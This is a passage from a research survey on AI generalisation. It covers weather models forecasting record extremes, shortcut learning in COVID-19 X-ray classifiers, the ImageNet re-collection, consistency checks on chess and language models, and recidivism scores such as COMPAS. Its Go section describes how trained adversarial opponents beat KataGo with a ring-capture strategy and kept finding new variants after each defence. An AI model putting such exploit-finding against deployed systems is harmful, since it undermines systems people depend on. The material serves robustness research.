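Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) had already done this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above was active anywhere, a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, then tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018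 to 2023.

The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the cyclone. The reduced training data contained no tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), while the test storms all fell below 970. One of them was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones first showed the storm weakening, and none showed it falling below 980 hPa within five days, which would have led people in its path to prepare for a moderate hurricane.

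The pattern held across the 20 storms. If a forecast started when the cyclone was already stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model weakened it towards the strengths in that data. The usual scores did not show the problem, because all the versions forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong cyclones about equally well.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet on data that left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions forecast the missing basin's Category 5 storms much better than the version trained without any strong cyclones, though usually not as well as the version trained on all the data. Training on strong cyclones in one ocean evidently improved forecasts in another. The many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, which form by a different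 mechanism, did not help. How well the model generalised depended on whether its training data contained a similar kind of storm somewhere in the world.

The records in Zhang and colleagues' results are local, so a record-breaking event doesn't necessarily fall outside a model's training data. A temperature that breaks London's July record may be ordinary in Seville, and a model trained on the whole world has data from both. Sun and colleagues' experiment is a much stricter test of extrapolation because the training data contained nothing comparable to its storms, but it covers only one type of event and one early model.

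### A forecast of the average

In October 2026 several preprints disputed Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that HRES and the AI models in the Zhang study forecast different quantities. HRES calculates one possible future, but developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast the average of all possible futures.

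Suppose that 38°C and 42°C are equally likely tomorrow and the record is 40°C. A forecast of 40°C is always wrong by two degrees, so its squared error is 4. A forecast of 42°C is right half the time and wrong by four degrees otherwise, so its average squared error is 8. A model trained to minimize squared error will therefore forecast 40°C and never predict a new record, even though the chance of one is 50%. A single run of a physics model would give either 38°C or 42°C, so it would predict a record half the time. An ensemble with half its members at each temperature would give the correct probability.

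Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that the same effect can produce the apparent cap. If 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44°C are equally likely, the best forecast of the average is 40°C. That forecast is on average three degrees too low on days that reach at least 42°C, and four degrees too low on days that reach 44°C. The shortfall grows as researchers select more extreme days, even though the forecast is the best possible of its kind.

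This explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. A physics run that was equally likely to give any of the five temperatures would also average 40°C. On the 44°C days it would be four degrees too low on average, like the AI forecast, and its squared error would be larger, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

For heat, part of the advantage was that HRES predicts records too often. In the preprint *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake in forecasts for 2022. Aurora is an AI model from Microsoft.

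| Model | Heat records missed | Predicted heat records that did not occur | Wind records missed | Predicted wind records that did not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison measured errors only where a record had occurred, so it did not count false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also found HRES best on that measure. They then used a score that penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, and HRES came last at longer lead times. Neither score suits everyone, because a city may lose lives by missing a deadly heatwave but only some money by opening cooling centres unnecessarily. After a statistical correction for each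 model's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, the forecasts contained similar amounts of information about records, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least.

Selecting only actual records could favour a model that overpredicts them, so Zhang and colleagues also ran tests that counted false alarms. HRES still did better than the AI models. Overprediction probably doesn't explain its advantage for wind, because HRES predicted almost exactly the right number of wind records and missed far fewer of them than the AI models did.

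Averaging doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' results either. They trained all the versions of FourCastNet in the same way, so any tendency to forecast the average affected all of them. Only the versions whose training data included strong tropical cyclones could forecast others.

### Ensemble against ensemble

Wessel and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. For record heat 72 hours ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, and so had a probability of zero in its raw forecasts. For WeatherNext 2, 9–17% of the records were hotter than every member.

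On 19 July 2022, London's temperature passed its previous July record. Even 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics ensemble forecast too low a temperature, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, the AI models at first forecast too high a temperature but became more accurate as the day approached, while the physics ensemble's forecasts were too low throughout.

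But weather services usually correct an ensemble's output statistically before they use it. Wessel and colleagues tried a simple correction based on the physics ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It reduced the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Most of the gap therefore came from a fault that weather services already know how to reduce. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. For every 100 it forecast, about 72 occurred, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext 2. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, which still left WeatherNext 2 clearly ahead.

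Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also in 2022 but on a coarser grid and with records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score combines the chance of a record with its size. It adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities for every temperature beyond the old record, such as the chances of exceeding 40°C, 40.1°C and so on. The score includes days without records, so false alarms count.

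Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. At ten days, only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better than the physics ensemble on wind records that broke the previous record by a wide margin.

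For heat, the AI ensembles' lead over the physics ensemble grew with the margin above the old record. If AI forecasts had a cap near that record, the AI ensembles should have done worse as the margin grew. Where the temperature passed the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in that month's maximum, their two-day forecasts scored 55–62% better than the physics ensemble's. But there were only 28 such cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from the physics ensemble's false alarms, since it forecast heat this extreme about eight times too often. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics ensemble on a measure of the whole forecast.

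Even for all heat records, forecast two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from times and places where no record occurred. Giving a low probability to records that don't occur is a real skill, but it is different from forecasting the ones that do. The cold results are better evidence of that second skill. For the most extreme cold, WeatherNext 2's error on the cases that occurred was about half the physics ensemble's.

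### Two versions of the truth

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many of the most extreme ones. The second result concerns much rarer events, and the two teams also checked the forecasts against different reference data.

Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers check forecasts against ERA5 or the starting fields of HRES, both of which combine observations with a physics model. The two often differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES fields, but only 317,268 were in both.

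For their main results, Wessel and colleagues used the HRES fields, which Google DeepMind had also used in the last stage of training WeatherNext 2. When forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI ensembles on records 72 hours ahead, when it was night over most land. The AI ensembles still scored better at 84 hours, during the day.

The choice of data for measuring errors also affects the original dispute. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison between HRES and the three single-forecast models for 2020, changing only that data. In forecasts two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when errors were measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were measured against its own starting fields. Zhang and colleagues had measured the AI models against ERA5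 and HRES against its own fields, which were slightly milder for the heat and cold records that ERA5 identified. They had also measured HRES and the operational versions of two AI models against the same HRES fields, and HRES did better, consistent with the later result. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets, so Zhang and colleagues' finding is much more secure for wind than for temperature.

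Weather stations offer a more independent check, although their measurements also go into both datasets. Against 5,778 stations, the AI lead held but was smaller than in the main results. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours, less than half the lead in the main results, and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

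### What would show a failure to generalise

The October studies of records all cover 2022, and none tests rain forecasts. They are also preprints, so other researchers may still find errors. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now running its own tests of AI ensembles.

Some of the records in Wessel and colleagues' study may have fallen within the range of the AI models' training data. The study defined a record by the weather up to 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. If a heatwave in 2019 had already broken the old record, the model could have learned from it. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only weather that broke the records up to 2021.

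AI ensembles still have trouble predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. In another October preprint, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN predicted locations better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, and the spread of their ensembles did not match the real uncertainty. Sun and colleagues explain that paths are easier to predict than strength because large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and these winds are common in the training data even when cyclones of its strength are not.

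The AI models in these comparisons also depend on physics models. They are trained on ERA5, which a physics model helped to produce, and start each forecast from an atmospheric state that a physics-based system has estimated. Their success shows that a learned model can replace a physics model in forecasting next week's weather from today's, but not that weather centres could stop using physics models altogether. A few newer models forecast directly from observations, but these comparisons did not include them.

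A poor score on rare events therefore does not by itself show that a model cannot generalise. GraphCast forecast an average of possible futures while HRES forecast just one, the main score ignored false alarms, and the temperature ranking depended on whose data were treated as the truth. Researchers need to rule out these explanations before they blame the training data. They also need to check that the events were new to the model, since a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data.

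WeatherNext 2 can forecast many local heat records, but that doesn't show how it would forecast heat unlike anything its training data contains for any part of the world. Researchers could find out by removing the most extreme heatwaves from the data, retraining an ensemble model and testing it on those heatwaves, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, but none of the October studies includes one. A likely reason is the amount of computing required. Sun and colleagues had to train 25 versions of FourCastNet, each of which took about a week on four specialised processors, and they chose that model partly because newer ones need much more computing to train.

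## Experiments that change the test conditions

Testing a finished model on altered inputs takes less work than retraining it on altered data. Researchers change one thing about the input that doesn't affect the right answer, then check whether the model still scores as high. For example, a patient has the same disease whatever typeface the hospital prints on the X-ray, so if a new typeface changes the model's diagnosis, the model has been using the typeface.

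### X-rays that gave away their source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models to detect the disease in chest X-rays, often with reported accuracies well over 90%. Few hospitals had large collections of X-rays from both infected and uninfected patients, so developers often took the two groups from different public collections. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) points out that some developers used X-rays of children aged one to five for the uninfected group. The infected patients were over 40 on average, so a model could score well by using ribcage size.

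DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained COVID-19 detection models in the same way as published ones. They used 408 images of infected patients, many of them copied from figures in scientific papers, and about 112,000 X-rays of uninfected patients from one American hospital. The models did well on held-back images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

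To find out what the models had been using, DeGrave and colleagues edited individual images. X-rays usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. The team swapped the letters on the X-rays of one infected and one uninfected patient. The model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, enough to turn a probability of 0.01% into 99%. The infected patient's odds fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's odds by as much, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds by more.

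Besides the letters, the models used shoulder position as a shortcut. The shoulders tended to sit at the top edge of the image in the infected group, and moving an uninfected patient's shoulders there raised the predicted odds of infection about 700-fold. The models also seemed to use the lungs somewhat, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease.

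Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped their images to the lungs to remove letters and arrows, and found an even larger gap. Their model had an AUC of 1.00 on held-back images from the sources it had trained on and 0.38, worse than chance, on images from new ones. They then trained a model on images of infected and uninfected patients from the same Spanish region, all prepared by one team. Its AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on new ones, so using more similar sources narrowed the gap but left more than half of it.

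The clearest demonstration comes from *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022), in which four networks meant to diagnose COVID-19 learned to recognise where an X-ray came from instead. The team trained them on infected patients from a Spanish collection and uninfected patients from COVIDx, a widely used mixture of online collections, then tested them with the sources reversed. The published scores imply that every network flagged more than 90% of the uninfected patients as infected. When the team trained on the reversed pairing and tested on the original one, the networks found only 4–8% of the infected patients.

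Blacking out everything except the lungs barely changed the scores of networks trained on COVIDx, so the clue they were still using had to be visible within the lung area. It was probably the contrast or noise of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found differences in sharpness and contrast between COVIDx images of infected and uninfected patients, but found none in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

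When Dhont and colleagues trained the networks only on the Spanish collection, which included patients with and without the infection, the shortcut mostly disappeared and the high scores fell. The networks found 59–71% of infected patients in that collection and 57–72% in COVIDx. These results held up in new data but were too poor for screening.

A test on outside data would have exposed most of these models, but a model can pass such a test partly by using a shortcut that also works at the new site. For example, if more men than women have the disease at both the old hospital and the new one, a model that recognises men will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still tell patients' sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals.

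### The same photographs, collected again

The X-ray developers had combined badly matched data, so their failures might reflect careless work more than a general weakness of learned models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran a gentler test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, building a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking the labels.

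Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per photograph, and from 96% to 90% with five guesses, a drop equal to about five years of progress. With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain a change of only about one point.

One possible cause was that years of competition had fitted the models to the old test, as can happen when many teams reuse the same items. In that case the newest models, which had benefited most from earlier results, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across all the models, a straight line described the relation well:

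new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The ten-point lead grew to about eleven, so progress on the old test had been real. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. Workers had checked how well each candidate picture matched its label, and when the researchers kept only the easiest pictures, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. A small choice about which pictures to keep could therefore change a model's score by more than the margin by which models had "beaten" people.

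If the new photographs were harder, people might have done worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this by having five people label 1,000 photographs from each set, shuffled together. The five had trained on 3,000 other photographs. An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture that had an ImageNet category.

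| Who labelled the photographs | Original set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

On the original photographs, FixRes scored higher than two of the five trained people. On the new test set, which was nearly identical, it scored lower than all five, because it lost about six points and none of them lost more than one.

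All five people were authors of the study, and three had seen the test photographs while preparing the labels at least six months earlier. The other two had not, and their scores were just as stable. With 1,000 photographs per set, each person's true accuracy could have dropped by about two points without being detected, but the models lost much more than that.

### Equal scores, different models

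The usual test, run before conditions change, cannot distinguish the models that will keep working from those that will fail. Suppose that in the training data every infected patient's X-ray shows both cloudy lungs and a slanted letter L. A model that looks only at the lungs and a model that looks only at the letter get the same score, and which one a developer ends up with may depend on the random numbers used to start training. At a hospital that prints upright letters, the lung model works as before but the letter model fails.

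D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently under other conditions. The developer's data and scoring rule don't determine which of these models to choose.

In the reversed test by Dhont and colleagues, all four networks found between 98% and 100% of infected patients on held-back images from familiar sources, so a hospital would have had little reason to prefer one over another. When the infected patients came from collections that the networks had not trained on, the four found 42%, 58%, 65% and 80% of them. The networks had different designs, so not all of the differences between them came from random starting values. But in Physics World's *Machine-learning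 models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that even one published set of directions can yield a range of models because training involves randomness, so his team trained and audited hundreds of them.

A good result for one model may therefore not carry over to the next version, even if the developer changes only the starting values, so each version needs its own stress test.

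### An amateur strategy that beats a superhuman player

People can argue about whether models were ever better than humans at image recognition, but not about whether they are better at Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, is far better than the best professionals. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

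The opponent learned by playing against frozen versions of KataGo. It began with random moves against an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. When planning a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the opponent first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule and trained the opponent again. It then learned to win by capturing stones, which a player does by occupying every empty point next to a group. The opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring in time and lost all of it at once.

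The opponent is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Human experts learned the ring strategy from the recorded games and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. It is already much better than any person with 4,096 search steps per move, but it still lost 72% of its games to the opponent with ten million.

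These results are possible because average skill and worst-case skill are different quantities. If a program meets opponent *i* in a share *pᵢ* of its games and wins a fraction *wᵢ* of those, then

average skill = Σ *pᵢwᵢ*, and worst-case skill = the smallest *wᵢ*

Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents equally often, beats 999 of them every time and wins 3% of its games against the last. Its average win rate is 99.9% and its worst is 3%. Further training against the 999 can't raise either figure by much. If the program then plays only the last opponent, it wins 3% of its games, even though its skill hasn't changed. Any test score is likewise an average, weighted by how common each kind of case was in the test, so a serious weakness in a rare kind of case hardly affects it.

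KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a strong player has little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs, so its training games probably contained few such rings of stones.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix a weakness that experts can describe in a sentence.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. From December 2022, he started some of KataGo's practice games, 0.08% at first, from hand-made positions that contained the ring. The improved KataGo never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved version, and its win rate rose to 92% with only a slight variation on the same strategy. The developer kept adding positions, and the team kept finding new variations. One won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version,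 even though KataGo was using 65,536 search steps per move. Another opponent exposed a different mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

For the next defence, the team automated this contest. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier opponents most of the time, but the last opponent won 90% of its games against it. Another opponent, trained outside these rounds, won 81% with less than 5% of the defender's computing. Human players find these variations on the ring similar and about equally easy to defend against.

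The remaining defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, which might explain why it misevaluates a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional level but also lost to ring attacks.

The defences did make attacks harder. The last opponent's win rate against the final KataGo from the nine rounds fell to 42% when KataGo used 65,536 search steps, and attacking a version that searches more takes more computing. KataGo may also have improved since the May 2024 version. But each retrained version did well against the attacks it was trained on and badly against a new one, so a developer's report that a model resists all known attacks is little evidence that it will resist the next one.

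### Finding errors without the right answer

In Go, the final score shows that KataGo blundered somewhere, but in many decisions people learn the right answer too late or never. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for errors by asking a model several questions whose correct answers must fit a known rule. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

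Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If Leela recommends a move, its rating of the position should stay about the same after that move. In 0.2% of 400,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, it put the chance at 0%, because the move had allowed White to force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced failures across the various consistency tests only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

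For forecasts, the rules of probability provide the checks. Suppose a model gives a recession a 50% chance, and a change of government a 60% chance if there is a recession. Those answers imply a 30% chance of both. If the model also gives a change of government a 40% chance, and a recession a 50% chance if the government changes, those answers imply a 20% chance of both. The two figures should be equal. GPT-4 failed this check on 59% of 51 sets of questions, only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, which failed on 69%. GPT-4 did much better on a simpler check, that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. It failed on 11% of questions, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5.

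The 59% failure rate looks worse than it is because Fluri and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to that check. On the simple check, a failure meant a discrepancy of more than 20 percentage points. On the other, they took the square root of the discrepancy, so a difference of just over 4 points between the two products counted as a failure. The effect of changing the prompt is more informative. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut failures on the simple check from 11% to 3%, but failures on the other check rose from 59% to 69%. A developer who trains a model to pass one check therefore can't assume that its forecasts have become more coherent in general.

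In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided from a suspect's record whether to grant bail. Fluri and colleagues made the records better or worse, for instance by changing the number of earlier crimes. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, which no view of the purpose of bail would justify.

Consistency checks can expose errors, but they can't show that a model is right. A model that refuses bail to everyone would pass this one perfectly. The failure rates reveal unreliable decisions in cases where no one could have checked them against the truth. They don't show that people would do better, because the study has no human comparison, and judges and forecasters contradict themselves too.

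### How far the failures carry over

Patients don't search for ways to fool a radiology model, so KataGo's losses are little evidence of how often such a model errs in a clinic. The chess results suggest that failures can be very rare when nobody looks for them. When Fluri and colleagues swapped White's and Black's positions, which shouldn't affect Leela's rating, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of cases. On a different check, a program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did.

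This is a good reason not to judge every model by its worst case, but it doesn't apply to the X-ray models, which failed without an attacker when the images came from somewhere else. It also doesn't apply to decisions in which someone gains from an error. People who want a loan, a benefit or an insurance payment have a reason to look for weaknesses and tell others about them. Go players did both for fun, and found new versions of the ring on their own.

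People also take shortcuts, as some did on Beger and colleagues' visual puzzles, and can do worse under changed conditions, as radiologists did in the mammogram reader study. A fair test therefore has to compare people and models under the same change, as Shankar and colleagues did. In their experiment, people handled the change better than the models. But the experiment covered only five people and one mild change to ordinary photographs, and the result could be reversed on another task.

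The most important reply is that larger models trained on broader data fail less, and some evidence supports this. In the ImageNet comparison, the standard network's accuracy fell by about eight points on the new photographs, while that of the two strongest models fell by between five and six. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5, and the newest AI weather ensembles forecast many record temperatures well.

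The improvement is uneven, though. FixRes trained on about 1,000 times as much data as the standard network but still lost six points where people lost at most one. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, still did worse on the ARC puzzles when Beger and colleagues changed the symbols. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from March 2025, notes that shortcut learning also affects X-ray models for other diseases, and that more accurately labelled and less biased data can help, though more data alone may not.

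The content of added data probably matters more than the amount. If a model uses a hospital's lettering on X-rays to predict disease, another million images with infected patients from one hospital and uninfected patients from another would strengthen that shortcut. A few hundred from a hospital that treats both would weaken it, because the lettering would no longer predict the disease. Ben Ahmed and colleagues gave their model 80 more images of each kind from sources where it had failed. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but they could not confirm that it had started to use signs of disease.

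Medical language models were trained on far broader data than the X-ray networks, so they may have different weaknesses, and the same method could find them. In the Boston emergency experiment, o1 outperformed the physicians on a nurse's first notes, which included a presumed diagnosis. Researchers could replace that diagnosis with a plausible but wrong one, leave the symptoms and measurements unchanged, and give the notes to both the model and the physicians. Some change in the answers would be reasonable, since a nurse's opinion is evidence. But if the model's accuracy fell much further than the physicians', part of its lead would have come from relying on the nurse's diagnosis.

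## Predicting what people will do from past records

A criminal record may show very little about what a defendant will do over the next two years, since much of that depends on events that haven't happened yet. This differs from diagnosing pneumonia from a chest X-ray, where the image shows signs of the illness even if a model relies on the lettering instead. Judges and parole boards still have to act on some expectation of what people will do, and many now consult a score calculated from past records.

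### Formulas against experts

The claim that such scores beat people is much older than machine learning. For his 1954 book, Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether prisoners would break parole. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the expert in 6–16%, so in roughly half there was little difference. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview material. Meehl put the result more strongly in a later preface, which appears in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, writing that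 no more than 5% of the studies favoured the expert.

Prediction rules have less of an advantage over human judgement in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that the rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement, and that rules that missed fewer cases usually also cleared fewer healthy people. One likely reason is that a doctor can examine the patient and notice a sign that the rule leaves out, while a parole board has no way to observe what a prisoner will do over the next two years.

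A model can also outperform people without predicting well. Suppose 30 of 100 parolees will reoffend, and a parole board flags 30 people, of whom 12 do. The board has some skill, since flagging 30 people at random would catch about nine reoffenders. But it has made 18 false alarms and missed 18 reoffenders, so it is right about only 64 people. Predicting that nobody will reoffend, without reading any files, would be right about 70. A formula that is right about 72 would therefore be superhuman by the usual definition, though it would be right about only two more people than that blanket prediction.

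People predict behavior from past records less accurately than formulas do, partly because people are less consistent. Judges also rarely learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to correct their errors.

### COMPAS and 400 strangers

COMPAS is one of the most widely used risk scores in American courts. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it draws on 137 questions that defendants are asked after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Separate models for violent crime and crime in general produce scores from 1 to 10, with 1–4 counted as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high.

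*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study used 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose later arrests were on record. Each of 400 participants read short descriptions of 50 defendants, with their age, sex, current charge and past offences, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right. Twenty people judged each defendant, so the researchers could also take a majority vote.

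The average participant was right 62% of the time, COMPAS 65% and the majority vote 67%. The AUC was 0.71 for the crowd and 0.70 for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then built their own formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that it was right 67% of the time.

Equivant, which sells COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 answers describe a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. The correction is fair and makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't make COMPAS look any better, because a court could apparently get the same accuracy from two facts it already has on file.

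Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the federal courts, published another rebuttal. Its title reverses the headline, describing the algorithm as more accurate than individual people and as good as a group of 20. Both descriptions are true. The comparison with individuals is more relevant because one judge usually decides alone, although these individuals were not judges.

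Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, found another difference in the same data. Two statistical models gave better-calibrated probabilities than the crowd. Bansak took the crowd's probability to be the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime. By that measure the crowd was overconfident, with too many defendants near 0% or 100%. But Dressel and Farid had asked only for yes or no. If all 20 people think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 answer yes, and the crowd's probability is 100%. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from not asking participants for probabilities.

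Bansak also shows that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, and warns against relying on any one participant. Much of that range is probably due to luck. If 400 people each had a 62% chance of answering any question correctly, their scores on 50 questions would still range from about 42% to 82%.

### What the score counts as an error

In all of these figures, a new arrest counts as a new crime. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, the computational social scientist Sharad Goel points out that arrests for minor offences depend on where police patrol, which is disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods. A model that predicts arrests accurately can therefore still be wrong about who breaks the law.

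Errors also fall unevenly by race. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it wrongly rated white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as Black defendants.

A model can have a higher false alarm rate in one group than in another even if its score means the same thing for both. Suppose that in each group 60% of the people the model flags reoffend, as do 30% of those it doesn't flag. In a group of 100 with 60 flags, 24 of the 52 people who don't reoffend are flagged, or 46%. In a group of 100 with 20 flags, 8 of the 64 who don't reoffend are flagged, or 12.5%. As long as recorded reoffending differs between the groups, an imperfect score cannot have both the same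 meaning and the same false alarm rate in each.

### Less feedback and more information

Goel also helped repeat the experiment under other conditions, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The researchers suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants in the original study saw only a few useful facts and learned from immediate feedback, and about half the defendants reoffended, so guessing too high or too low mattered less. In the new study, 645 people made 32,250 predictions as probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers randomly chose who got feedback and used four sets of cases. The table shows the results for the two sets from the Broward County data.

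| | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with this outcome | 48% | 11% |
| People with feedback, right | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback, right | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS, right | 65% | 89% |
| Simple statistical model, right | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting no arrest for anyone, right | 52% | 89% |

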